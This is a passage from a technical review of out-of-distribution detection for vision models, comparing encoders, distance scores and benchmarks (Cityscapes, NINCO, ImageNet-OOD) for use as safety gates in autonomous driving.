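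A foundation model has learned from far more varied images than the classifier has, so it is more likely to represent the cyclist as something distinct. It also works when the manufacturer keeps the classifier's internals secret, which Keser and colleagues stress as a practical advantage. However, the car has to run a second network on every frame, and that network may cause needless rejections by reacting to things the classifier ignores. It may also have different blind spots from its own training.

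Keser and colleagues compared the options on Cityscapes. These are AUROC values for encoders of the same basic design, ResNet50:

| Source of the embedding and rule | Real road hazards | Inserted objects | Dense synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network being monitored, nearest neighbors | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet, Gaussian mixture | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
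| CLIP image encoder, Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The separate encoders did much better, but the comparison changes both the encoder and the scoring rule, so it doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Signals from the monitored network can also perform well. A score based on its gradients reached 0.98 on fog, but only 0.45 on inserted objects. An encoder also scores higher in the table if it detects differences that the segmentation network would have handled well.

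A middle course is to fine-tune a pretrained encoder by continuing to train it on the familiar images and their labels. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning a vision transformer, a common type of encoder, raised the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.67 to 0.94. They suspect that fine-tuning removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The relative distance, which is meant to reduce the influence of such features, no longer helped afterwards. The result suggests that a general encoder may contain the right information but give it too little weight. However, fine-tuning could make the encoder share more of the classifier's blind spots, since both then learn from the same labels.

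A detector can also use both sources. *COOkeD* (2025) combines a classifier trained on the task with CLIP's comparison of images and class names, and computes its score from the combination. A simple gate could similarly calculate one distance in each embedding and reject the label if either is too large. At the same thresholds, it would catch more errors than either distance alone but also raise more false alarms.

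### Showing the nearest training images

An engineer can learn very little from a score of 0.83 alone. A rule that finds neighbors can also return those training images for a person to inspect. If an image of an electric scooter at night is accepted as familiar and its nearest neighbors are all dark, empty streets, the encoder probably placed the image near them because of the darkness, without picking up the rider.

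Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, do this at every layer of the classifier. For each layer $\lambda$, their program finds the $k$ training images with the most similar activations and records the set of their labels, $\Omega_\lambda$. It then counts how many of these labels disagree with a candidate label $j$:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\right|$$

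The program checks whether a count is unusually high by computing the same count for labelled images kept out of training, using their correct labels. The support for label $j$ is the share of those images whose count is at least as high as the count for label $j$. The program predicts the label with the most support, and the credibility of the prediction is that label's support.

For instance, three layers with five neighbors each give 15 neighbors. If 12 of them are trucks, the other 3 give "truck" a count of 3. If 40 of 100 held-out images have a count of 3 or more, the credibility is 0.40. If an image's best label has a count of 9, and only 2 of the 100 held-out images have a count that high, its credibility is 0.02. Subtracting the credibility from 1 gives a distance score. The correct label of a familiar image has a support of 0.05 or less only about 5% of the time, so a gate that rejects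 predictions with a credibility of 0.05 or less should reject at most about 5% of familiar images.

Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, tested a network trained on handwritten digits with images of printed letters. Its softmax confidence was medium to high for many of the letters, but credibility was low for all of them. They suggest that a doctor could look at the patient records behind a diagnosis to decide how far to trust it. But credibility depends on whether the neighbors' labels agree, not on how far away the neighbors are. A very strange image could have 15 distant neighbors that are all trucks, and its credibility would be high. Showing those neighbors to a person would help, because they would see that none of the images resembles the input.

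Searching every layer is also expensive, since the early layers of these networks produce tens of thousands of numbers. Yang and colleagues reduce the search by storing a small set of typical training images, which they call memories. Their program picks a random frame, removes all frames within a chosen distance of it, and repeats this until none is left. It then tries out replacements to bring the memories closer to the frames they represent. This reduced 4,488 frames from a driving simulator to 145 memories, or to 36 with a larger distance. A new frame $x$ is familiar if it lies close to memories that represent many training frames, which the program measures by the density

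$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, K_h\left(D(x, m_j)\right)$$

where $m_1, \dots, m_k$ are the nearest memories, $w_j$ is the share of training frames represented by $m_j$ among those memories, and $K_h$ is a function that falls to zero as the distance $D$ grows.

For each frame, an operator can see the closest memory. If the program rejects the frame, it also marks the regions that differ most, if they are concentrated in one place. In the runs with the cyclist, it highlighted the rider in red. With 145 memories, the program raised the alarm before the collision in all 27 runs, and with 36 it missed two. It took about 20 milliseconds per frame with 145 memories and about 6 with 36.

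Yang and colleagues measure distance by structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and correlation in small windows of pixels, so their results do not test learned features. Simulated frames from one kind of road also resemble each other far more closely than real frames do. The memories would work equally well with distances between embeddings, but the red highlighting would not carry over directly, because a number in an embedding usually does not correspond to a single place in the image.

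## Benchmark tests of separating familiar from unfamiliar images

Researchers usually test a distance score by treating one dataset as familiar and others as unfamiliar. They fit the scoring rule to the familiar dataset's training images, score held-out images from that dataset and images from the others, and report AUROC or FPR95. An image's dataset determines whether it counts as unfamiliar, so nobody has to judge images individually. The test therefore takes little enough effort to repeat on the same images for dozens of encoders and rules.

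A good result shows that the score separates two collections of images, but not which difference between them the score responded to. Collections usually differ in several ways, including camera, resolution and file compression. If one camera took all the familiar images and another took all the unfamiliar ones, a score that responded only to the camera would have an AUROC of 1.

### New objects on German streets

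Keser and colleagues tested how well 19 encoders separate familiar from unfamiliar driving images, with Cityscapes as the familiar dataset. The encoders came from four families of foundation models: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO detects objects described in text, but they used only its image encoder. They combined each encoder with five scoring rules: average similarity to the training images, similarity to the mean embedding, a one-class support vector machine, a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow.

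The response to new objects was tested on two datasets. Lost and Found contains real photographs of German roads with hazards such as traffic cones and lost cargo. Bravo-Synobj contains Cityscapes images to which an image generator has added an object. The table shows one encoder from each family, with the rule that had the lowest FPR95.

| Encoder | Real hazards: AUROC / FPR95 | Inserted objects: AUROC / FPR95 |
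|---|---|---|
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 0.94 / 0.23 (mixture) | 0.94 / 0.43 (flow) |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 0.87 / 0.45 (mixture) | 0.86 / 0.59 (mixture) |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 0.90 / 0.30 (average similarity) | 0.86 / 0.69 (flow) |
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 0.95 / 0.16 (flow) | 0.99 / 0.02 (flow) |

A gate that uses Grounding DINO and a flow, and accepts 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images, would miss 16% of the images with real hazards and 2% of those with inserted objects. Scores computed inside a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes did far worse. The nearest-neighbor distance already compared with CLIP had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.49, and five other scores, based mainly on the network's label outputs, ranged from 0.50 to 0.61.

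The choice of rule made a large difference for Grounding DINO, whose FPR95 on inserted objects was 0.83 with average similarity and 0.02 with a flow. The CLIP encoder in the table had an AUROC of 0.93 or 0.94 on inserted objects with all five rules, but on real hazards a flow worsened its FPR95 from 0.23 to 0.37. The best rule therefore depends on the encoder, so an engineer can't choose the rule first.

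The headline results come from the best of 95 combinations of encoder and rule, selected by their performance on the test images. They overstate the performance a manufacturer could expect, since it has to choose a combination before the car meets anything unfamiliar. Luck is unlikely to explain the results entirely, because both versions of Grounding DINO reached 0.16 on real hazards when paired with a flow, and the larger one was also among the best in most of the weather tests.

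The 0.02 on inserted objects is harder to interpret. The familiar and unfamiliar images show the same kind of street through the same camera, so a score can't separate them by camera differences. But a generator may leave traces in the pixels it produces, and a sensitive score could detect those traces instead of the object. The real hazards come from separate recordings, but they have no such traces, so I would give more weight to the 0.16.

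Keser and colleagues credit the varied pretraining of foundation models for their better results. The same architecture trained only on ImageNet, also with a flow, had an FPR95 of 0.44 on real hazards and 0.53 on inserted objects. But part of that gap could arise because they joined the features of the encoder's last three layers for Grounding DINO, which probably keeps more detail about small objects than the last layer alone. A large ImageNet classifier (ViT-L/16) also did better on real hazards than any version of DINO, with an FPR95 of 0.39 using average similarity, so foundation models are not always better.

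### Weather, light and another country

For covariate shift, the team used Cityscapes images with synthetic fog, lens flare or raindrops, and the real bad-weather images of ACDC. In the ACDC tests, that dataset's own clear-weather images served as the familiar ones, which keeps the camera and the places the same. These are the FPR95 values with a flow, for the same four encoders:

| Condition | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 | Grounding DINO |
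|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic drops on the lens | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Real fog | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Real night | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Real rain | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Real snow | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

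DINOv2 misses more than half of the densely fogged images and 83% of the lightly fogged ones. Representing a foggy street much like a clear one may make an encoder very good for recognizing streets, but it also makes the encoder poor at detecting fog.

Rain gave the most uneven results. Grounding DINO caught every image with drops on the lens but missed 35% of the real rain images, which mostly show wet roads after rain rather than falling water. Missing rain may matter more than missing fog, since rain hurt the detectors in Mahin and colleagues' study far more. Night hurt them most, but Grounding DINO missed only 2% of night images. FPR95 counts missed images of light fog and dark streets equally, so a low average doesn't guarantee that a score catches the dangerous conditions.

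Keser and colleagues also tested a set of road obstacles photographed in varied conditions and the Indian Driving Dataset, both of which combine new objects with a new appearance. FPR95 was 0 or 0.01 for the CLIP, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO encoders with a flow. They had expected this because two shifts together take an image farther from the training data than one. The near-zero rates also mean that these datasets are too easy for ranking the better encoders.

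The larger Grounding DINO encoder performed best but was also the slowest. It handled about 16 full-resolution images per second on a data-center graphics processor, compared with 64 for the fastest version of CLIP. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames or shrinking the images, but shrinking them could make small hazards harder to detect.

### Filtering images of Indian roads

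Separating datasets is useful to a car only if its own network handles the rejected images badly. Keser and colleagues tested this with three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and applied to images of Indian roads. They used Grounding DINO with a flow to rank the Indian images by distance from Cityscapes, and kept only the closest. The table gives the mean overlap score (mIoU), in percent.

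| Images kept | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Closest 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Closest 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Closest 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

The mIoU score improved at every step for all three networks, even though the distance calculation used nothing from inside them. Keeping a random quarter of the images should leave mIoU roughly unchanged, so the distance carries information about where segmentation fails. Mean accuracy improved less. It rose from 62.84% to 65.19% for ResNet50 and fell slightly at the last step for the other two networks.

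The strictest filter gains only 5.8 points of mIoU while discarding three quarters of the images. If mIoU were a simple average over images, which is only roughly true, the discarded images would have scored about 42, compared with 49 for those kept. Most of the discarded images were therefore not much worse than the ones that passed.

The filter also differs from the gate measured in the benchmark, because it ranks the Indian images against each other instead of applying a fixed threshold. With this encoder and rule, FPR95 on the Indian images was 0, so a gate that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images would reject practically all the Indian ones. Ranking avoids that outcome, but a car would need a fixed threshold. Keser and colleagues describe setting one with a few familiar and a few unfamiliar samples. Computing the score requires no unfamiliar images, but setting the threshold this way does,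 and the threshold may suit only the kinds of shift in those samples. Keser and colleagues also assumed that whatever replaces a rejected output works perfectly, such as a flawless handover to a driver who makes no mistakes.

### Test sets graded by distance

Images of Indian roads were easy to tell from images of German roads, but images of small objects on a German road were harder to tell apart from them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured this kind of difficulty before testing any scores. They treated four datasets of small photographs, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as familiar and used CLIP's embedding to compute four distances from each one to the unfamiliar datasets.

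Two of the distances compare whole datasets. One of these, the Fréchet distance, depends on how far apart the two means are and how much the covariance matrices differ. The other two average over single images, measuring how far each lies from the closest familiar class, represented by either its mean embedding or its name. A clustering program then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far. These are some of the values for CIFAR-10:

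| Test images | Fréchet distance | Average distance to the closest class mean | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, held out | 0.003 | 0.63 | familiar |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.81 | near |
| Tiny ImageNet (varied objects) | 0.32 | 0.93 | near |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.70 | 0.86 | mid |
| Textures | 0.67 | 1.06 | far |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.64 | 1.15 | far |

House numbers are the farthest of these datasets by Fréchet distance, but they are closer than Tiny ImageNet by distance to the class means. The order of the datasets depends on the distance formula even within one encoder, and the three grades are a compromise between four rankings.

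Claros Olivares and Brockmeier then compared about 20 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer they fine-tuned. Their main measures average, over all possible thresholds, how often accepted outputs are wrong. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at separating correct from incorrect labels on familiar images with both networks. On near datasets, the convolutional network's best scores included two simple ones computed from the label outputs, and NNGuide, which combines such a score with similarity to nearby training images. Scores that use the geometry of the embedding became more important on mid and far datasets. With the transformer, a gradient score and a reconstruction error computed from the embedding were consistently competitive.

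They conclude that the learned representation matters more than the scoring rule. The results for Grounding DINO only partly fit this, since changing the rule there turned a nearly useless score into a nearly perfect one. The comparison ranks the scores and groups those that are statistically tied, so it doesn't show how large the differences are. Its grades also depend on CLIP, so two datasets that CLIP cannot tell apart will count as near even if people find them very different.

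### Familiar objects in "unfamiliar" test sets

All of these results assume that the unfamiliar images really are unfamiliar. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked this for the datasets of unfamiliar images commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. It counted how many of 400 random images from each dataset showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Supposedly unfamiliar dataset | Images with a familiar object |
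|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlap between the class lists. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". Others come from what an individual picture happens to contain, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

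Supposedly unfamiliar test images that contain familiar objects raise the measured error rate of even a perfect detector. In Species, 57% of the images contain familiar objects. A gate that accepts 95% of familiar images should accept about 95% of these too, so its measured FPR95 would be about 54% even if it made no real mistakes. Better classifiers are penalized more, because they are more likely to recognize a familiar object in the background. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognized the oranges behind the animal and was confident enough for the gate to accept the image, which counted as an error. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough for the gate to reject the image, which counted as correct.

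When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contamination had therefore made the advantage of Mahalanobis distance with this transformer look smaller than it was.

Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images from 64 classes, each checked for familiar objects. Results vary widely between classes. The best detector on average, a transformer with Mahalanobis distance, missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions. It also missed 84% of the donuts, confused with bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, confused with burritos. People also find the fur seals hard, but not the donuts. A version of the transformer trained on more classes correctly identified 92% of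 the fur seals, so this kind of network can learn the difference. A detector with a good average over the 64 classes could similarly fail to flag an electric scooter rider among pedestrians.

Researchers still use these images as a hard test, as in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Newer scores perform better, but even with Mahalanobis++, the accurate classifier SwinV2-B still missed almost a third of NINCO's images. Among methods from 2026, Javid and colleagues' diffusion score has the best reported results on pairs of similar datasets, but that test differs from NINCO's, which uses closely related classes.

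### New classes or just a new style

A clean dataset can still mislead if its images come from a different source. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built the *ImageNet-OOD* test set from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come, so familiar and unfamiliar images went through the same collection process. They removed ambiguous classes and spent 26 hours checking the rest by hand, which left 31,807 images from 637 classes.

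They compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns below give the average AUROC for separating ordinary ImageNet photographs from two sets of new classes. OpenImage-O comes from a different source than the ImageNet photographs, while ImageNet-OOD comes from the same source. The last column uses sketches of familiar classes instead of the ordinary photographs.

| Score | Photographs vs. OpenImage-O | Photographs vs. ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs. ImageNet-OOD |
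|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Largest label output | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| k-th nearest neighbor | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ViM and ASH-B are newer scores that use both the embedding and the label outputs. They beat softmax confidence by 4.3 and 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O, but on ImageNet-OOD ViM had no advantage and ASH-B was 0.3 points behind. The two pure distance scores lost even more, 11 and 17 points, and the nearest-neighbor score was not far above chance. No score in the comparison beat softmax confidence by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD.

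OpenImage-O also contains different classes, some of which may be easier, so the change of source may not explain the whole drop. The sketches are more direct evidence. With an AUROC of 0.263, a sketch of a familiar class got a higher nearest-neighbor distance than a photograph of a new class almost three times out of four, so these distances responded more to drawing style than to what the image showed.

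Yang and colleagues supported this with two further experiments. In the first, they used a separate encoder to select new-class photographs and restyled images of familiar classes that were equally far from ImageNet. Three newer scores still flagged the restyled images more readily than the new-class photographs. In the second, they computed scores from networks with random weights, which have no training data and so no familiar images. AUROC should then be about 0.5, and it was on ImageNet-OOD. But the scores rated blurred images as clearly more unfamiliar than ordinary ones, and noisy images as less unfamiliar. Running an untrained encoder on the fog and rain datasets would take little computation and would show how much of the results on those datasets comes from simple image statistics.

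Whether sensitivity to style is a fault depends on the purpose. A score that reacts to darkness is useful in a car whose detector fails at night, but it would be a nuisance if the detector worked well in the dark. Yang and colleagues also tested how well each score picked out the images that the classifier got wrong. On ordinary photographs mixed with ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence reached 0.869, compared with 0.659 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.550 for nearest neighbors. However, all 13 networks had been trained only on ImageNet. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance clearly beat softmax confidence with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, though it often did worse with other models.

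### Overlap with pretraining data

Results from foundation models are harder to interpret because their pretraining data may include the test images. DINOv2's pretraining collection contains both Cityscapes and ACDC. Keser and colleagues point out that their best results came from CLIP and Grounding DINO, so DINOv2's overlap can't explain those results. They found none of their test datasets in Grounding DINO's training data. CLIP's training set of 400 million image-text pairs is not public, and they argue only that driving datasets look very different from typical web images.

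An encoder may also have learned the test classes from other pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more with the NINCO classes that also occur there. They found no substantial difference, which suggests that the overlap had little effect in that case. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier didn't fully check their pretrained transformer for such overlap and warn that it could favor some scores. Nobody has measured the overlap for CLIP and Grounding DINO on road hazards.

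It is fair to test an encoder that was trained on the test classes, as long as it wasn't trained on the test images. A manufacturer would benefit from an encoder that had already learned about scooters from web images, even if the car's own classifier had not. But Grounding DINO learned from large collections of labelled everyday objects, which probably included some of the hazards in Lost and Found. Its FPR95 of 0.16 may therefore be too optimistic for objects that neither the classifier nor the encoder was trained on.

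## Analyses of why feature distances fail

A distance score can miss an unfamiliar image because the encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a training image, or because the distance formula gives too little weight to a clear difference between their embeddings. The first problem calls for a different encoder and the second for a different formula, but a benchmark's error rate doesn't show which problem caused the errors. Several research teams have therefore examined the embeddings directly.

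### Features that classification does not require

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects to the whole practice of detecting unfamiliar images with a classifier trained only on familiar ones. Distance in the classifier's embedding measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, not whether the image came from the training distribution. A familiar truck can have unusual features if it is seen from a rare angle, and an animal of a kind absent from the training data can still have features close to those of the training images.

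Li and colleagues argue that a classifier lowers its training error by learning features that separate the known classes from each other. Features that would only separate the known classes from unknown ones don't lower that error. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. Fur alone might be enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have fur too. The network's embeddings of dog images overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

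Softmax confidence can't make up for such an overlap, because the last layer computes the label outputs from the same embedding. In a similar experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as for real trucks.

### Missing information and poor weighting

Three classes are an extreme case. A network that has to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs many more features, and some of them may also help detect unfamiliar images. To estimate how much information such networks retain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings from four ImageNet networks, labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, and tested it on held-out embeddings of both kinds. No real gate has the advantage of these labels, yet on difficult test sets such as ImageNet-OOD this "oracle" still could not separate the two groups cleanly. They call the gap between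 its AUROC and 1 irreducible, meaning that no method based on these features can close it.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Suppose the familiar embeddings lie around 0 on a line and the unfamiliar ones around −3 and 3. A linear classifier can only favor one end of the line, so its AUROC is about 0.5, but distance from 0 separates the groups almost perfectly. The oracle's error therefore estimates the missing information but doesn't set a strict limit.

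To measure the effect of weighting, the team used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar embeddings, taken together, vary most. They then computed Mahalanobis distance in only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and kept whichever number gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average compared with using every direction. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle, so most of their avoidable error came from irrelevant directions.

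A developer can't simply copy this improvement, because choosing the directions required the unfamiliar images. The choice also didn't carry over from one kind of unfamiliar image to another. With the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection clearly worse on textures and on the plants of iNaturalist. A direction that responds to small wheels might help separate scooter riders from pedestrians, but it would only add noise if the unfamiliar object were a mattress on the road. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel irrelevant directions using only familiar images, gave little or no improvement for the transformers on ImageNet-OOD.

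Fitting the embeddings of familiar images more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues gradually blended the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis formula with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. Each step worsened the fit but improved detection of ImageNet-OOD.

They explain how this can happen with a single feature whose values are normally distributed around 0 for familiar images and around 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Distance from 0, the true center of the familiar images, gives an AUROC of 0.86. Distance from a point far to the left of both groups gives 0.92, because familiar images with values such as −2 no longer get high scores. But this second score would have an AUROC of only 0.08 if the unfamiliar images lay around −2 instead, so a formula that works better for one kind of unfamiliar image can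 do much worse on another.

Showing the classifier examples of unfamiliar images has a similar limit. The team trained a network to sort images into keyboards, porcupines and "unfamiliar", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unfamiliar class. It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, presumably because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

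### Separate encoders and the question a gate asks

The argument about what training rewards applies less to a separate encoder. DINOv2 learned from broad image data without the labels "airplane", "cat" and "truck", so nothing in its training pushes it to merge dogs with cats. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection. But among the 12 networks of different sizes they compared, even the largest DINOv2 encoder gave the oracle an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical score was well below the oracle's at every size, and using the unfamiliar images to select directions closed much of the gap.

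For a separate encoder, poor weighting seems to be a larger problem than missing information. A general encoder might make weighting harder because it represents many differences that are irrelevant to any given task.

Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Bayes' rule shows what this would take:

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{unfamiliar})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

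A distance score is a proxy only for the denominator, $p(x \mid \text{familiar})$. Estimating the numerator requires knowing what unfamiliar images look like, and Li and colleagues themselves give autonomous driving as a case where every unfamiliar image is different. They are right that distance scores omit the numerator, but any method that estimates it has to make an assumption about images nobody has collected yet.

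A safety gate must also determine whether the classifier's label is wrong, which is a separate question from whether the input is unfamiliar. For an object of a new class, every available label is wrong, so the two questions have the same answer and the criticism applies in full. Under covariate shift, the answers can differ. Suppose a truck in fog has exactly the same classifier embedding as a truck on a clear day. The last layer will correctly label both "truck", so the gate should accept the foggy image even though it is unfamiliar. A dog with the same embedding as a cat would be labeled "cat", so the gate should reject it, but its distance in the classifier's embedding is just as small.

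A separate encoder could tell the dog from the cats, but it may also react to the fog and reject the correctly labelled truck. Each option handles one of the two images well, so the choice depends partly on which mistakes the classifier makes most often.

Training a classifier to signal every departure from its training data can also make it less accurate on familiar classes. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, a method that adds unfamiliar images to the training set and trains the network to make uncertain predictions on them. It improved the detection of most kinds of new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on photographs of familiar classes that came from other sources or had added noise, blur or fog. A network that labels foggy images correctly is more useful to a car that has to drive in fog than one that only flags them.

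### Why one formula suits some encoders better than others

If poor weighting is the main obstacle, it would help to know in advance which encoders a given formula suits. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) studies this for about 20 pretrained encoders, with ImageNet as the familiar dataset. It starts from the form of Mahalanobis distance that adds up squared deviations along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, each divided by the variance in that direction. Directions with very little variance can therefore dominate the result.

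Whether dropping some directions helps depends on the encoder. Janiak and colleagues computed the distance with only the highest-variance directions, then with only the lowest-variance ones, varying how many they used. Some encoders reached nearly their best result with a few directions, and others needed most of them. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K did best using mainly the low-variance directions. Ren and colleagues had found the useful signal in the high-variance directions of a CIFAR-100 network, so no single rule about which directions to drop would suit both networks.

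Two familiar images at the same distance from the class mean can also get very different scores. At a distance of 2, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1 along an axis with variance 4 and 16 along an axis with variance 0.25. If the scores of familiar images vary widely, a gate that accepts 95% of them needs a high threshold, which lets more unfamiliar images through.

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the familiar embeddings that predict success, and settled on two. One is the local intrinsic dimensionality, $m$, which is roughly the number of directions in which an embedding's close neighbors are spread out. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbors; on a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^m$. They estimate $m$ for each embedding from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to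 its nearest neighbors, with $k = 50$, and average the results:

$$m = \frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\left(r_k / r_j\right)}$$

The other property is how quickly the variance within classes falls from one axis to the next. It is measured by the slope $s$ of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of these variances, sorted from largest to smallest. If each variance is 1% smaller than the one before, $s$ is about −0.01. A steep slope means that images of one class differ mostly in a few directions.

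Encoders with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to have a lower FPR95. Janiak and colleagues' conference slides give the strength of this correlation as about 0.85. The product can be calculated without unfamiliar images, so a manufacturer could use it to shortlist encoders. But Janiak and colleagues chose this measure after comparing more than a dozen candidates on these same encoders, so the correlation is likely to be weaker on new ones.

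### Scaling the embeddings

They also used the product to adjust embeddings without retraining the encoder. Mahalanobis++ scales every embedding to length 1, which removes all differences in length. Janiak and colleagues make the strength of this step adjustable:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}$$

Dividing an embedding $z$ by $\|z\|^\beta$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. For embeddings of length 4 and 16, $\beta = 0$ changes nothing, $\beta = 0.5$ gives lengths of 2 and 4, and $\beta = 1$ gives 1 and 1, as in Mahalanobis++. A negative $\beta$ increases the difference in length, so $\beta = -1$ gives 16 and 256. The class means and covariance matrix have to be recomputed after scaling, which changes the distances between images and not just their units.

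To choose $\beta$ without using unfamiliar images, they compute $m|s|$ for values of $\beta$ from −2 to 2. The resulting curve usually rises and then falls, though for some encoders it falls and then rises. They pick the turning point, which they define as the value inside the range whose $m|s|$ differs most from the average of $m|s|$ at the two ends.

These are some of the results for Mahalanobis distance, given as FPR95 in percent and averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. EVA02 is another family of pretrained vision transformers.

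| Encoder | No scaling ($\beta = 0$) | Unit length ($\beta = 1$) | Chosen $\beta$ | Relative distance, no scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet-21K then ImageNet | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 26.9 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K then ImageNet | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| DINOv2 | 33.8 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 41.4 |
| Large EVA02, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 37.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
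| EVA02, trained on ImageNet-21K labels | 56.5 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 36.7 |
| Average of 21 encoders | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 38.3 |

Choosing $\beta$ gained only 0.4 percentage points over unit length on average. For the 12 encoders in the main comparison, FPR95 was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% with unit length and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. Differences between encoders are far larger, and classification accuracy predicts them poorly. The large EVA02 encoder labels 84.8% of ImageNet images correctly and has an FPR95 of 37.0% without scaling, while the large vision transformer labels 83.6% correctly and has an FPR95 of 25.3%.

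Across encoders, a lower product goes with better detection, but within one encoder the rule usually picks the $\beta$ that gives the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relation across encoders need not determine the one within an encoder. They propose that the product reflects how widely the scores of familiar images spread. A fitted formula based on similar quantities tracked that spread only moderately as $\beta$ changed, with a median rank correlation of 0.54. For now, the product is best treated as an empirical guide that has been tested only on ImageNet.

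Results for a single encoder also vary greatly with the kind of unfamiliar image. With DINOv2 and no scaling, the gate missed 1.4% of the iNaturalist plants and 77.3% of the SSB-hard images. The SSB-hard figure is too high, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 41.6% of the images they sampled from that dataset. If the gate correctly accepted 95% of the images with familiar objects, it still missed about 65% of the others.

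### Training on a single domain

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) calls a training set single-domain if all its classes share a visual context, such as one type of microscope or satellite. Classifiers trained on such a set have a particular weakness, because features of the shared context help to distinguish its images from other images but not its classes from each other.

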